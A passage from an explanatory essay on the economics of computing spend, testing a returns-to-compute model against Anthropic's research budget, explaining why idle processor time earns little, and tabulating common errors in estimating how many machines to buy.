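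Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion left $1.8 billion after the cost of serving users, and the model's figure is 30% of that, or $540 million. Anthropic spent nearly eight times as much, $4.1 billion, on computing for research and training. However, if its final training runs took the same share of that budget as at the three other developers, 10% to 23%, they cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion, which is close to the model's figure. Hao and Merrill do not include the experiments that lead to better training methods.

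Expected growth alone could account for the rest of the budget. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If it still had 40% left after the cost of serving users, 30% of the remainder would be about $4 billion, nearly all of what it spent on research and training computing the year before. An ε of 0.3 is therefore compatible with a research budget almost as large as current revenue. The close match does not confirm the model, because it depends on the version most favourable to spending and assumes that Anthropic foresaw its growth.

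Hao and Merrill acknowledge that competitors could change the best level of spending. They also leave out the possibility that better AI models speed up the development of the next ones, which would justify spending more.

### Why spare processor time can be worth so little

The opposite puzzle is why nobody wants more computing when it is cheap. In 2019, anyone could rent a processor for about 2.5 cents an hour, roughly a 300th of the US minimum wage. People still couldn't find a use for spare processors that was worth more than a few cents an hour. That seems odd, but the cancer researchers at MD Anderson had run into the same problem years earlier.

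Processor time is only part of the cost of a result. Someone also has to think of the job, write the program, supply the data and use the answer. Suppose a job needs 100 hours of processor time, costing $2.50, and two hours of a researcher's time, costing $100. If the result is worth $90, the job isn't worth doing even if the processor time were free.

Sharing computers can make spare machine time more valuable, because different groups need the machines at different times. AI agents may also make it more valuable, since they can do some of the thinking needed to put idle processors to use. That may be one reason the leading buyers of AI chips are now short of computing capacity.

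An agent can check its estimate by looking at what its last few machines do. If 100 of the forecasting firm's 1,000 machines sit idle at the busiest time of day, another machine is worth almost nothing, even though the average machine earns $10,000 a year. If jobs are always waiting, the value of the best waiting job indicates what more capacity would add.

### Common errors

Most of the common errors lead an agent with sublinear returns to buy too many machines. The third row of the table uses the earlier example, where each try costs $1,000, the average success rate is 1%, and a success is worth $1 million. In the other rows, a single machine costs $1,000 a year and produces $10,000 of value, as at the start of this section's example.

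| Error | Usual effect on the estimate | Example | Mistaken purchase | Best purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using average value for marginal value | Too high | ε is 0.6 | 316 | 88 |
| Extending a local exponent too far | Too high | ε falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after 1,000 machines | 3.5 billion | 1,800 |
| Treating correlated attempts as independent | Too high | Half of the problems are impossible, and tries on the rest succeed 2% of the time | 230 tries | 114 tries |
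| Holding prices fixed for a very large buyer | Too high | The price of every machine rises 7% each time the order doubles | 88 | 30 |
| Omitting a scarce input | Too high | Half of a measured ε of 0.6 came from data that will no longer grow | 88 | 5 |

The first error has the opposite effect when returns are superlinear. Marginal value is then higher than average value, so an agent that uses the average may buy too little or nothing. The agent can also underestimate the exponent if it measures below a threshold, before most of the value has appeared. If machines can't avoid repeating one another's work, the agent may need more tries to reach the few valuable results, as with Scherer's darts.

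Two other errors usually make an estimate too low. An agent that coordinates its machines poorly during testing may measure only half the exponent that better coordination would give, and one that counts only this year's earnings misses what it could gain by reinvesting them.

Errors in the same direction can add up to a large loss. In the example with rising prices, an agent that confuses average with marginal value and also assumes a fixed price will buy 316 machines instead of 30. It will lose about $238,000 a year, when it could have made a profit of $35,000.
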